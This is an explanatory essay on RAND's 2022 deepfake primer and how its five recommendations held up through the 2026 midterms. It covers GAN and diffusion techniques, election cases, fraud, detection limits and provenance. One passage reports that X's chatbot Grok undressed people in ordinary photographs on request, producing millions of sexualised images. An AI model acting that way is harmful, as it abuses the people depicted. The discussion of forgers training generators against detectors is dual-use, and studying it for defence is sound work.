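# RAND's 2022 Primer on Deepfakes and Disinformation, and How Its Recommendations Have Held Up

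## What the primer said in July 2022

In July 2022 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation, published Todd Helmus's *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation*, an introduction to deepfakes for policymakers. A deepfake is a video, image or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Helmus, a behavioural scientist with a doctorate in clinical psychology, specialises in disinformation, terrorism and social media. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the paper. Helmus reviewed the published literature and consulted 12 experts on disinformation, but ran no experiments.

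Disinformation is false information that people spread on purpose, while misinformation is false information whatever the intent. A reader who believes a propagandist's invented story and passes it on is spreading misinformation. A shallow fake is a misleading recording made with ordinary editing, without AI. Helmus's example is a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed down until she sounded drunk. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Politicians were benefiting in this way before deepfakes were much of a worry. In 2017, Donald Trump began calling the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording that had embarrassed him, fake.

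The primer describes four technologies: deepfake video, voice cloning, deepfake images and machine-written text. Several of its cases of actual harm involve technologies cheaper than video. The head of a British energy firm wired €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier's account after a phone call in what seemed to be his boss's voice. A LinkedIn profile for "Katie Jones", who claimed to work at a Washington think tank, used a face that experts judged to be AI-made, and its connections included an official in the Trump administration. Propagandists like such faces because anyone can find the original of a stolen photograph with a reverse image search. Helmus still concentrates on video when he discusses risks and remedies, although in 2022 it was the hardest of the four to fake well.

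### How a GAN makes a fake

Helmus explains deepfake video through the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN is a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image from the training data or a generated one, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training pushes the discriminator to score real images close to 1 and generated images close to 0, and pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator scores close to 1.

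The generator never has direct access to a real photograph. It learns only through the discriminator, whose errors determine how it changes, according to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Goodfellow and colleagues analysed an ideal case, which real networks only approximate, where the two models can be any functions. The contest then has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and the discriminator gives every image a ½ probability of being real.

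A detector is software that estimates from a file's content whether AI made or altered it. A discriminator does the same job, so a forger who gets hold of a good detector can train a generator to fool it. This is also true of generators other than GANs, so the primer's point still applied even though image generation was moving to diffusion models, which work differently. *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024) explains that diffusion models give higher quality and more variety.

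Helmus illustrates the work behind a first-rate deepfake with a series of TikTok videos from spring 2021 in which Tom Cruise appears to speak. The makers needed an actor who could impersonate Cruise well, and they trained their models for two months on many hours of real footage of him. They then checked the result frame by frame for giveaways such as unnatural eye movements. The two professional graphics cards they used cost upward of $5,795 each, which is little for a government or a serious political campaign, but the footage, training time and actor were harder to obtain.

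### The dangers

Helmus takes his list of four dangers from a 2020 paper by Christoffer Waldemarsson for the Alliance of Democracies. A deepfake could manipulate an election, for instance by showing a candidate in a sexual or criminal act just before a close vote. It could deepen social divisions, a danger Helmus associates with American partisans as well as Russian propagandists. It could lower trust in institutions and authorities, and Waldemarsson imagined a viral fake of a violent police officer, or of a judge privately discussing how to get round the law. Deepfakes could also undermine journalism, partly through the liar's dividend, because once convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss any genuine footage as fake.

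The primer warns separately about harm to women, the only harm from deepfake videos that it described as already happening. Pornography was among the first uses of deepfakes. Software could put a chosen woman's face over a performer's, rarely with her consent, and a site called DeepNude altered ordinary photographs, mostly of women, to make them appear naked. Helmus treats this as both abuse and a security problem, because the same method could humiliate or compromise candidates, journalists and intelligence officers. A Russian-backed campaign had already used ordinary photo editing to put the face of the Ukrainian parliamentarian Svitlana Zalishchuk onto pornographic images. He adds that all these harms could be worse in developing countries with fragile democracies and ethnic conflict, where platforms spent little on moderation.

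Evidence that deepfakes changed minds was limited. One review that Helmus cites found only 21 studies that had tested deepfakes experimentally on real users. In one of the largest studies of political video, with more than 7,000 participants, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw a fake video of it than when they read about it, but the effect on their attitudes and intentions was small. Soubhik Barari and colleagues found that deepfakes were no better than headlines or audio at persuading people that invented scandals were real. But a Korean team found that people considered deepfake videos more vivid, persuasive and credible than fake articles, and were more inclined to share them. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that deepfakes left viewers uncertain more often than deceived, and that this uncertainty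 lowered their trust in news on social media. Together, these results seemed to support fears of harm to journalism more than fears that one video could swing an election, though none of the experiments could reproduce the last days of a campaign.

### What held deepfakes back

Some commentators had been confident that a deepfake would hit the 2020 presidential election, but none did. Most of the primer's explanation for this comes from Tim Hwang's *Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in July 2020.

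The simplest reason was that shallow fakes were cheaper and worked. The Pelosi video did not have to be realistic, because it confirmed what its audience already thought of her. Matthew Stamm, a Drexel University engineer who had worked on detection for the Pentagon's research agency, made much the same point when Nextgov asked him about the primer for *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022). He agreed that excellent deepfakes were neither easy nor cheap to make, but was not sure how much that mattered.

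Good deepfakes also required skill, money and time. If a fake took months to make, its makers had to plan that far ahead, and events could make it useless before it was ready. Intelligence agencies could also discover the preparations. The models needed many thousands of images of their target, which were easy to collect for a film star or a president but not for an intelligence officer.

An attacker with a good model also had a reason to leave it unused. Detectors are trained on known fakes, so each fake the attacker releases makes the model's next one easier to catch. Hwang therefore expected a sophisticated attacker to build a custom model and hold it back for a key moment, such as the week before an election. Helmus borrows the term "zero day" for this from computer security, where it means a software flaw that the developers do not yet know about. The last restraint was the risk of sanctions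 or diplomatic pressure, since investigators would probably detect a major fake and identify the culprit.

These last two restraints are in tension. An attacker holds a model in reserve so that detectors will miss its output when the attacker finally uses it. A fake that investigators expose a week after an election has already had its effect, so the prospect of punishment deters only an attacker who minds being named.

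Helmus was more pessimistic about detection in general than Hwang, his main source. He saw an arms race that was "decidedly in favor" of the forgers. Hwang thought that fakes made with widely shared tools would multiply but that detectors could largely contain them, because popular tools leave plenty of examples to train on. He saw tailored fakes by capable actors as the greater threat over time. In *Deepfakes* (2020), a companion primer for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Hwang predicted a long stalemate between forgers and detectors and warned that deepfakes might distract attention from why people believe false stories.

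He also said that the restraints would not last, calling them "relatively time-bound". He predicted that fakes would become faster and easier to make and would need much less data, until eventually a phone app would be enough. More people would then make them, and each would be less likely to be caught.

### The five recommendations

The primer ends with five recommendations, addressed mainly to the US government but also to researchers, technology companies, news organisations and civil society.

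1. The United States should run wargames on how a foreign adversary would weigh the opportunity, benefits and risks of using a deepfake, and should identify deterrence strategies that could change the decision. Intelligence agencies should invest in ways of learning early that an adversary is developing deepfake technology or preparing a particular fake.
2. Government, researchers and platforms should keep improving detectors. They should build a "deepfake zoo", a shared collection of known deepfakes for training and testing, and spread radioactive data, which is training data with an imperceptible alteration that leaves a detectable mark on any model trained on it. Researchers should keep studying how best to label deepfakes for viewers. Government and others should also explore limiting access to the best detectors, perhaps by keeping government-funded ones in reserve for fakes that threaten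 national security.
3. Media literacy, which means teaching people to question sources and judge whether content is credible, should continue on two tracks. One builds general resistance to disinformation, through school curricula and short online lessons, with particular attention to shallow fakes. The other warns people directly about deepfakes. Helmus wants a larger federal role, with the Department of Education supporting curricula that have proved to work, the State Department supporting programmes abroad, especially in Eastern Europe, and the Department of Homeland Security helping to develop lessons that can reach large numbers.
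4. Government and technology companies should pay for better tools for open-source investigation, the checking of content with publicly available tools and records. Journalists and civic groups need good detectors, a reverse search that works on video, a way to follow a piece of content across platforms to its source, and software that maps the networks of accounts spreading it. People without technical training should be able to use all of these, and funders should pay for teaching them how.
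5. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that had released its technical standard in January 2022, should work with others to spread the use of provenance records. These are signed information attached to a file that states where it came from and how it was edited.

Early warning, part of the first recommendation, depends on deepfakes being hard to make, and Helmus expected that difficulty to disappear. Agencies might notice a project that takes two months, a trained actor and a large archive of footage, but they are much less likely to notice a fake that one person makes on a phone in an afternoon. Deterrence holds up better over time, but it works on foreign governments and hardly at all on anonymous domestic partisans. Helmus drew this distinction on the podcast NATO DEEP Dive some months after the primer came out. He thought that domestic actors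 would almost certainly use fakes against politicians, that a foreign state would have to consider the consequences of being caught, and that wargames could show which consequences would deter it.

Helmus's second and fourth recommendations are in tension over who should have good detectors. Hwang, from whom the primer took both the zoo and the radioactive data, had wanted detection spread widely, with regular training for journalists and grants to turn research into simple apps. Helmus lists high-quality detectors first among journalists' needs, but he also suggests keeping the best ones from the public, since forgers would use them to build fakes that evade detection. Both concerns are reasonable, and the second has a practical basis because a GAN improves its fakes by testing them against a detector. Helmus leaves the choice to a "multistakeholder deliberation process" and concedes that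 it would be difficult to coordinate.

The media literacy proposal also has a drawback. Helmus writes that once good fakes are cheap to make, teachers may have to encourage mistrust of any video that lacks a provenance record. He accepts that this would make the public less inclined to take video at face value, and thinks the loss may be necessary. But it would also increase the "liar's dividend" by making it easier for anyone caught on an ordinary phone camera to dismiss real footage as fake, unless most authentic footage carried a provenance record by then.

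### Laws and platform policy

The primer surveys five kinds of existing efforts: detection, provenance, regulation, open-source investigation and journalism, and media literacy. It also makes five recommendations, which leave out regulation and add wargames. The two lists are easy to confuse, and summaries of the primer often include regulation among its recommendations. SMA's *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), a write-up of a talk Helmus gave that November, puts "new government regulations" first among the measures against deepfakes.

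The primer describes a 2019 Texas law that made it a crime to distribute, within 30 days of an election, a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. California had a similar ban covering the 60 days before an election, due to expire at the start of 2023, and a law that let people sue over sexually explicit fakes made without their consent. In Congress, one bill would have required labels on all deepfakes, and another would have made it a crime to create one in order to help commit a crime or civil wrong. Helmus repeats legal scholar Nina Brown's objection that the second bill forbade only what was already illegal.

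Helmus objects generally that American criminal law offers limited protection against forgers abroad and that courts might strike down laws of this kind under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. When the host of NATO DEEP Dive asked whether the technology could be regulated, Helmus brought up the state laws and said of their chances in court that he would "probably not bet on it". The primer neither recommends any of these laws nor calls for their repeal.

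The primer supports only one bill, the Deepfake Task Force Act from Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters. The act would have set up a task force under the Department of Homeland Security to pursue standards for verifying where digital content came from, rather than punish people for making deepfakes. Helmus mentions it under his fifth recommendation as "one potential approach" to spreading provenance records.

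The primer also has no separate recommendation on platform policy. Helmus scatters his suggestions for social media companies through the paper. They could share their collections of synthetic media with detector developers, they will need a way to label the deepfakes they find, and they should help pay for investigators' tools and keep teaching their users. He does not propose rules on what they must take down, or penalties if they do nothing.

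### The 2024 paper

In April 2024, after ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E had brought generative AI to the general public, Helmus and his RAND colleague Bilva Chandra published *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses*. Helmus and Chandra (2024) cover more ground than the primer, including dangerous non-state groups and people who spread false content unintentionally. They are also more reserved about remedies. They say at the outset that they "avoid offering specific recommendations" for policy and instead try to summarise the strengths and limitations of the major proposals. In its abstract for the paper, RAND promises "tangible and detailed" solutions for government and society, but the paper itself sets out options and leaves the choice to the reader, whereas the primer's recommendations were addressed to particular departments.

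## How the threat developed, and how the government prepared

### Cost, skill and data

Helmus expected deepfakes to become quicker and easier to make, and they soon did. In August 2022, a month after the primer came out, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on a good home computer. To train a diffusion model like this one, developers add random noise to photographs in many small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes the noise it predicts, guided by a written description. The two models in a GAN have to improve together, and training often fails when one gets too far ahead of the other. A diffusion model has one network with one fixed task, which made it practical to train on billions of captioned images.

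The makers of the Tom Cruise videos had spent two months training models on a single face. With a diffusion model, a company does the expensive training once, and users then generate images by typing a sentence. Also in August 2022, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method that could teach an already trained model a new person or object from three to five photographs. The primer had assumed that many thousands were needed.

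Voice cloning also became easier. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model trained on 60,000 hours of English speech that could imitate a new speaker's voice from a three-second recording. A year later, shortly before the New Hampshire primary, voters there received calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them not to vote. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, made the recording for a political consultant. He told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

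The robocall was a short audio message heard over the phone, so it was easier to fake than a convincing video of Tom Cruise. But video has since become easy to fake too. In late 2026, a user can give a consumer video generator a written prompt, plus a photograph if the clip has to show a particular person, and get a short clip with matching speech within minutes. The user needs no impersonator, graphics card or archive of footage. The big services refuse many requests to depict real people, so a forger's main obstacle is often the provider's rules.

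This also weakens Hwang's argument that a capable attacker would hold a good model in reserve. Saving a model for the week before an election made sense when building another took months.

### The 2024 elections

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year since these tools had reached the public. That December, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every case in the WIRED AI Elections Project, a database of known uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. They judged whether each case involved an intent to deceive and, if it did, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

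They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning accounted for 22 of the cases, and in 19 of those the apparent aim was only to improve a campaign's materials. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his side of conversations with voters and had a clone of his voice read it out. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from government retaliation.

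Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found shallow fakes seven times as often as AI-made content. In one shallow fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

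Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand, because false stories spread mostly among people who already agree with them and don't need them to be well produced. The primer's account of the Pelosi video used the same reasoning, and the 2024 cases gave it much more support than it had in 2022.

However, the database could only include fakes that somebody had noticed. It would miss a fake voice message that circulated in a family chat group without being exposed, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there may be many gaps, but point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, covering a longer period, had only 133 entries. Their cost estimates are also for single fakes. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand videos would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and any actor hired to make them could expose the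 deception.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how common deepfakes were among ordinary posts. The study ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and classed 5.86% of the election-related images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones drew only 0.12% of views on X. The detector will have missed some deepfakes and flagged some genuine images, and the study could not examine private messages, but its results match the 2024 cases in that political deepfakes were present and had a modest audience.

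### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used the technology on a much larger scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. In May 2026 it counted 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September, when it published *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the count was 164 ads and just under $80 million. Its mid-October report, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), put the spending at $137 million. The group had by then found 220 ads in 34 states, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total of $187 million, from the journalism institute Poynter, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting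 AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democrats for 12%. The rest came from independent candidates and issue groups. The Republican share was 90% in the post-election figures that Deck cites.

The researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and having their staff look for telltale visuals. They call the result an undercount because editors can use AI in ways viewers wouldn't notice. But it may be too high as a measure of deepfakes, because it includes the full cost of airing any ad "generated or enhanced" with AI, whether or not the ad shows a real person doing something invented. The method may also explain part of the partisan split, since reporters are drawn to fakes of opponents but not to AI-made backgrounds. The $137 million was less than 1.5% of total campaign spending,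 which AdImpact, a firm that tracks advertising, estimated at more than $10 billion in October, as Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which he seemed to stand before a Texas flag and call radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat. Reuters reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) that he had never filmed it. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six AI-made ads mocking him over several days, according to PolitiFact. His opponent, the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, ran an AI-made ad in which Talarico appeared to rewrite the Book of Genesis and finally draw himself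 in crayon, wearing a crown. The ad used remarks Talarico had really made, and a notice about AI appeared 20 seconds in.

The primer's first recommendation was designed for a foreign government deciding whether a deepfake was worth the risk of being caught. Paxton's campaign and the Republican committee put their own names on their deepfakes, so investigators had nobody to unmask, and the threat of sanctions was irrelevant to a domestic campaign. Helmus had foreseen domestic fakes, but he seems to have expected their makers to hide, and his recommendation gave the government no way to influence advertisers who identified themselves.

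Talarico won by 12 points, according to *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026). After Republican losses across the country, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not worked, and Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The Texas result is good evidence that a heavily deepfaked candidate can win comfortably, but we can infer little from it about how many votes the ads moved, because nobody knows what the margin would have been without them and the two sides spent a total of $560 million on the race.

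The ads may also have lost their sponsors some goodwill. Greenwood reports a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. But people's responses to a tactic can differ from what they tell pollsters about it, and ordinary negative advertising is also unpopular.

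### Whether people believe deepfakes

Experiments can compare the effects of watching a persuasive message on video, reading it as a transcript, and seeing no message, which an election cannot. Wittenberg and colleagues made this comparison in a study that the primer cites for its small effects on attitudes. They took their 72 clips from existing persuasive videos rather than making deepfakes, so their result is about video in general.

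Newer research gives some reason to think that good deepfakes are more convincing than the early ones. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visible flaws in a deepfake video made its message less credible and the source less vivid. If so, experiments that used the clumsy fakes of a few years ago probably understated how convincing a deepfake without visible flaws can be.

In three experiments published in 2026, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. They warned some participants that the video was fake, but many of those who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The samples were small, and participants knew nothing else about the person on screen. Voters have usually made up their minds about a well-known politician, so a fake is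 less likely to change their judgment.

The best evidence for the liar's dividend comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who published five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then, in some versions, read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. When participants read about the scandal, the denial raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. When they saw it on video, the denial made little or no difference. But the researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common. Video's protection against false denials depends on people believing that it is hard to fake, and the 2026 campaign gave American voters many reasons to doubt that. Experts interviewed for *AI is making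 it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried about this.

Denials outside the laboratory have had mixed results. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a recording as a deepfake, arguing that anyone could have cloned his voice from public samples. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compared the public's responses with those to a recording that was AI-generated. People trusted the disputed recording less than the AI-generated one and were more uncertain about it. But some mocked Ardol's excuse, and one told him he was not important enough to fake. Suspicion can also hurt a politician who is telling the truth. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) recounts that when President Ali Bongo of Gabon spoke stiffly in a video after a long illness, opponents claimed that the video was a deepfake and that he was unfit or dead, and soldiers attempted a coup.

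### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud and sexual abuse using deepfakes had already become routine while researchers were looking for effects on elections. Both appear in the primer as examples, but none of its recommendations is mainly about either.

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) still lists the 2019 call to the British energy firm among notable deepfake incidents. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which the finance director and other colleagues were all deepfakes. Deepfakes are more useful for fraud than for politics, where the audience is large, already has opinions and includes journalists. A fraudster needs to convince only one person for an hour or so, and can succeed even if everyone finds out the next day.

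Sexual deepfakes harm their victims even when every viewer knows the images are fake, so the only restraint in Hwang's list that protected victims was the difficulty of making them. DeepNude, the primer's example, was a specialist program that users had to seek out. By the beginning of 2026, the difficulty had gone. Users of X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in ordinary photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

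### Exercises and attributions

The government did take up the idea of rehearsing for a deepfake. In December 2023, the second-in-command officials of the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice met in the White House Situation Room to practise for the 2024 election. *Biden officials confront limits of federal response*, by Sean Lyngaas of CNN, describes the meeting based on accounts from four people familiar with it. In one scenario, Chinese operatives had made an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots.

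The officials spent nearly an hour discussing whether and how to tell the public if they were not certain that China was responsible. A public warning could spread the video further. If an American might have been involved, speaking out could look like taking sides or restricting speech. The officials preferred to leave public statements to state election officials, and no agency offered to lead a federal response. Adam Hickey, who had worked on election security at the Justice Department, told Lyngaas that officials would face accusations of meddling unless their proof was "virtually undisputable".

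In the same month, Arizona held a two-day exercise in Mesa for officials from all 15 of its counties. According to the Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series*, it was the first election exercise to include deepfakes, alongside cyberattacks and natural disasters. The FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), OpenAI and Microsoft took part or observed. But of the 33 states that answered CNN's questions about deepfakes, fewer than half mentioned any training, policy or programme designed to deal with them.

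In their exercises, the White House and Arizona practised how to respond after a fake was released. Helmus had asked for a different kind of wargame, played from the adversary's side. Practising the response was probably more urgent, given how the Situation Room meeting went, but officials learned little about deterrence from it.

Ten months after the exercise, a real case closely resembled its scenario. On 24 October 2024 a video spread online that seemed to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump. County officials said the same day that it was fake. The next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence jointly attributed it to Russian influence actors, and on 1 November they did the same for a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant boasting of voting several times in Georgia. The agencies had hesitated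 in the exercise, but this time they had a local denial to build on and attributed the Bucks County video within a day.

Yet the two videos relied on staged scenes and people playing parts, which a forger could have used decades earlier. Intelligence officials had said in September that Russia was producing more AI content about the election than any other country, but they thought AI had sped up influence campaigns without yet transforming them. Being caught did not stop the Russian operators, who released the Georgia video within a week of the first attribution. On 31 December, eight weeks after the election, the Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it accused of using AI to make disinformation about the election, including a manipulated video about a vice-presidential candidate.

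### Cuts to the federal offices

The new administration then dismantled much of the system that had produced those warnings. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the bureau had set up after Russia interfered in the 2016 election. She wrote in a memorandum that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of "further weaponization". In the same weeks CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave and stopped funding a centre through which state and local election offices shared warnings.

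The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 when Congress let its authority lapse. Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025, saying it had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had helped silence Americans. In August, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence assessments behind the 2024 warnings. She called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

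James Rubin, who led the Global Engagement Center under Biden, called the State Department closure unilateral disarmament in an information war with Russia and China. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, disputed that Gabbard's centre was redundant, because Congress had created it to stop agencies from duplicating one another's work. The complaint about free speech is harder to dismiss as a pretext, since the officials in the Situation Room had themselves feared that a warning might look like interference in domestic politics. But that complaint is weak when applied to the Bucks County and Georgia statements, in which the agencies named a foreign government and left Americans free to say what they liked about the videos.

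Helmus had wanted intelligence agencies to invest in learning early about an adversary's deepfakes. The 2026 midterms were the first national elections since these cuts. The cuts also make it harder to judge how much foreign fakery there was, because fewer officials were assigned to look for it and tell the public.

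## Telling fakes from genuine recordings: detectors, investigators' tools and public training

Better detectors, better tools for investigators and a more alert public are all ways to expose a fake after its release. Helmus was most pessimistic about detectors, and his main evidence was a contest Facebook had run for detector developers.

### The Facebook challenge and the mathematical limit

The contest drew more than 2,000 entrants. For its dataset, Facebook paid 3,426 actors who agreed to let it swap their faces, and produced more than 100,000 clips (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, 2020). Most of the fakes were made with an autoencoder, not a GAN. A face-swapping autoencoder uses one encoder to reduce any face to a compact description of features such as pose and lighting. It has a separate decoder for each of two people, which draws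 that person's face from the description. Encoding a frame of one actor and passing the result through the other's decoder produces the second actor's face in the first actor's pose.

The best entries reached 82% accuracy on the contest's public test set but only 65% on a hidden set of 10,000 clips, which included fakes from the internet. Helmus found the lower figure unsurprising, because he believed detection has a "fundamental mathematical limit" and that good enough fakes will be indistinguishable from real images. He cites Agarwal and Varshney (2019). Their paper, *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, treats detection as a statistical test of whether an image is genuine or came from a GAN, and shows that the better the GAN imitates real images, the more errors the test must make.

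The simplest version of the limit uses the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake content. This is the largest possible gap between the share of fakes and the share of genuine files that fall into any one set. It is 0 if the two kinds of content have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. A detector in effect picks such a set, the files it flags. If it misses a share *m* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine files, the gap between the two flagged shares is (1 − *m*) − *f*. That gap cannot exceed TV, so

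*f* + *m* ≥ 1 − TV.

On a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine files, accuracy is 1 − (*f* + *m*)/2 and therefore at most (1 + TV)/2. For the ideal generator that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, TV is 0, so no detector can do better than guessing.

Half the clips in Facebook's hidden set were fake, so the formula applies. An accuracy of 0.65 means that (1 + TV)/2 was at least 0.65, so TV was at least 0.3. TV could have been much higher, even 1, which would have made a perfect detector possible, so the contest did not show that detectors had reached the limit. Unfamiliar material is a simpler explanation for the fall from 82% to 65%. Dolhansky and colleagues called detection an unsolved problem, but they were more hopeful than Helmus, reporting that a detector trained only on their clips could also work on real deepfakes.

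Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how often a detector's alarms will be right in practice, because few of the videos people post are deepfakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine videos. It flags 90 fakes and 990 genuine videos, so only about 8% of its alarms are right. For nine alarms in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker who looks only at suspicious videos. If half of those are fake, nine alarms in ten are right. False alarms can also inflate estimates of how common deepfakes are. In the survey of the 2025 Canadian election, a detector classed 5.86% of election images as deepfakes, and a false-alarm rate of 3% would account for about half of those.

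### Detectors on real deepfakes

The most informative recent tests use deepfakes that people have posted online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Detectors were scored by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was lower than on older test sets by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, enough to bring an almost perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors outperformed the open-source ones but not forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

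*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos of political content from social media, all verified by fact-checkers or news organisations. The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of about 75% for images and 74% for videos. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones, but all struggled, and simple manipulations could reduce their accuracy, especially on video. The sample is small and mostly American, so small differences between detectors mean little, but the general result agrees with *Deepfake-Eval-2024*.

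Part of the explanation is that researchers train detectors on clean material. One standard source of genuine faces has images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while most of the political images were 720p or 480p, probably because platforms had shrunk them. Compression may also lower the maximum accuracy a detector can reach. If a platform compresses every upload in the same way, the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake images can fall but cannot rise, because compression can only remove evidence. Detectors also tend to look for altered faces, whereas a political fake may show a burning flag or a protest seen from above. A shallow fake may contain no trace of AI. Lin and colleagues warn that a platform that relies on detectors could persuade its users that anything unflagged is trustworthy.

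Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, call detectors' failure to generalise to new generators the central open problem. If so, detectors in 2026 are failing mainly because they have not been trained on enough recent fakes. That is a problem for anyone using them now, but it is easier to fix than a mathematical limit would be. It also supports Helmus's proposal for a deepfake zoo.

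### The zoo, radioactive data and access to detectors

Researchers have built several deepfake zoos, though not the single shared one that the recommendation suggests. Facebook's clips were an early example. A later collection, DF40, covers 40 ways of making fakes, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* lists newer zoos with around a million clips from commercial video generators. Lin and colleagues drew their test from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which its curators continually update. The database also holds genuine recordings that people had falsely called deepfakes, which makes it useful for countering the liar's dividend. Zoos need continued funding for new fakes because they become outdated quickly. Facebook's, for example, contains face swaps from before diffusion models became dominant.

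Radioactive data have had less success. Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced them in 2020, using networks that sort photographs into categories. Such a network turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, and learns a matching list of weights for each category. The researchers chose a secret random direction for each category, then imperceptibly altered the pixels of some photographs so that their features shifted in that direction. Training on these photographs shifts a network's weights in the same direction. To test a suspect network, the researchers measured the angle between its weights and the secret direction. The two are almost perpendicular in a network that was not trained on marked data, and a standard formula gives the odds of a closer alignment by chance. With only 1% of the training photographs marked, those odds were below 1 in 10,000.

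That test identifies a marked model, but a journalist with a suspicious video usually has no model to examine. Helmus addressed this problem with research by Ning Yu and colleagues, who found that marks in image generators' training data also appeared in the generated images. Nobody seems to have released radioactive video on the scale he wanted. By 2022 developers had already collected billions of unmarked images, and a forger could soon teach a model a new face from a few photographs he chose himself. Companies have instead put watermarks in their generators' output.

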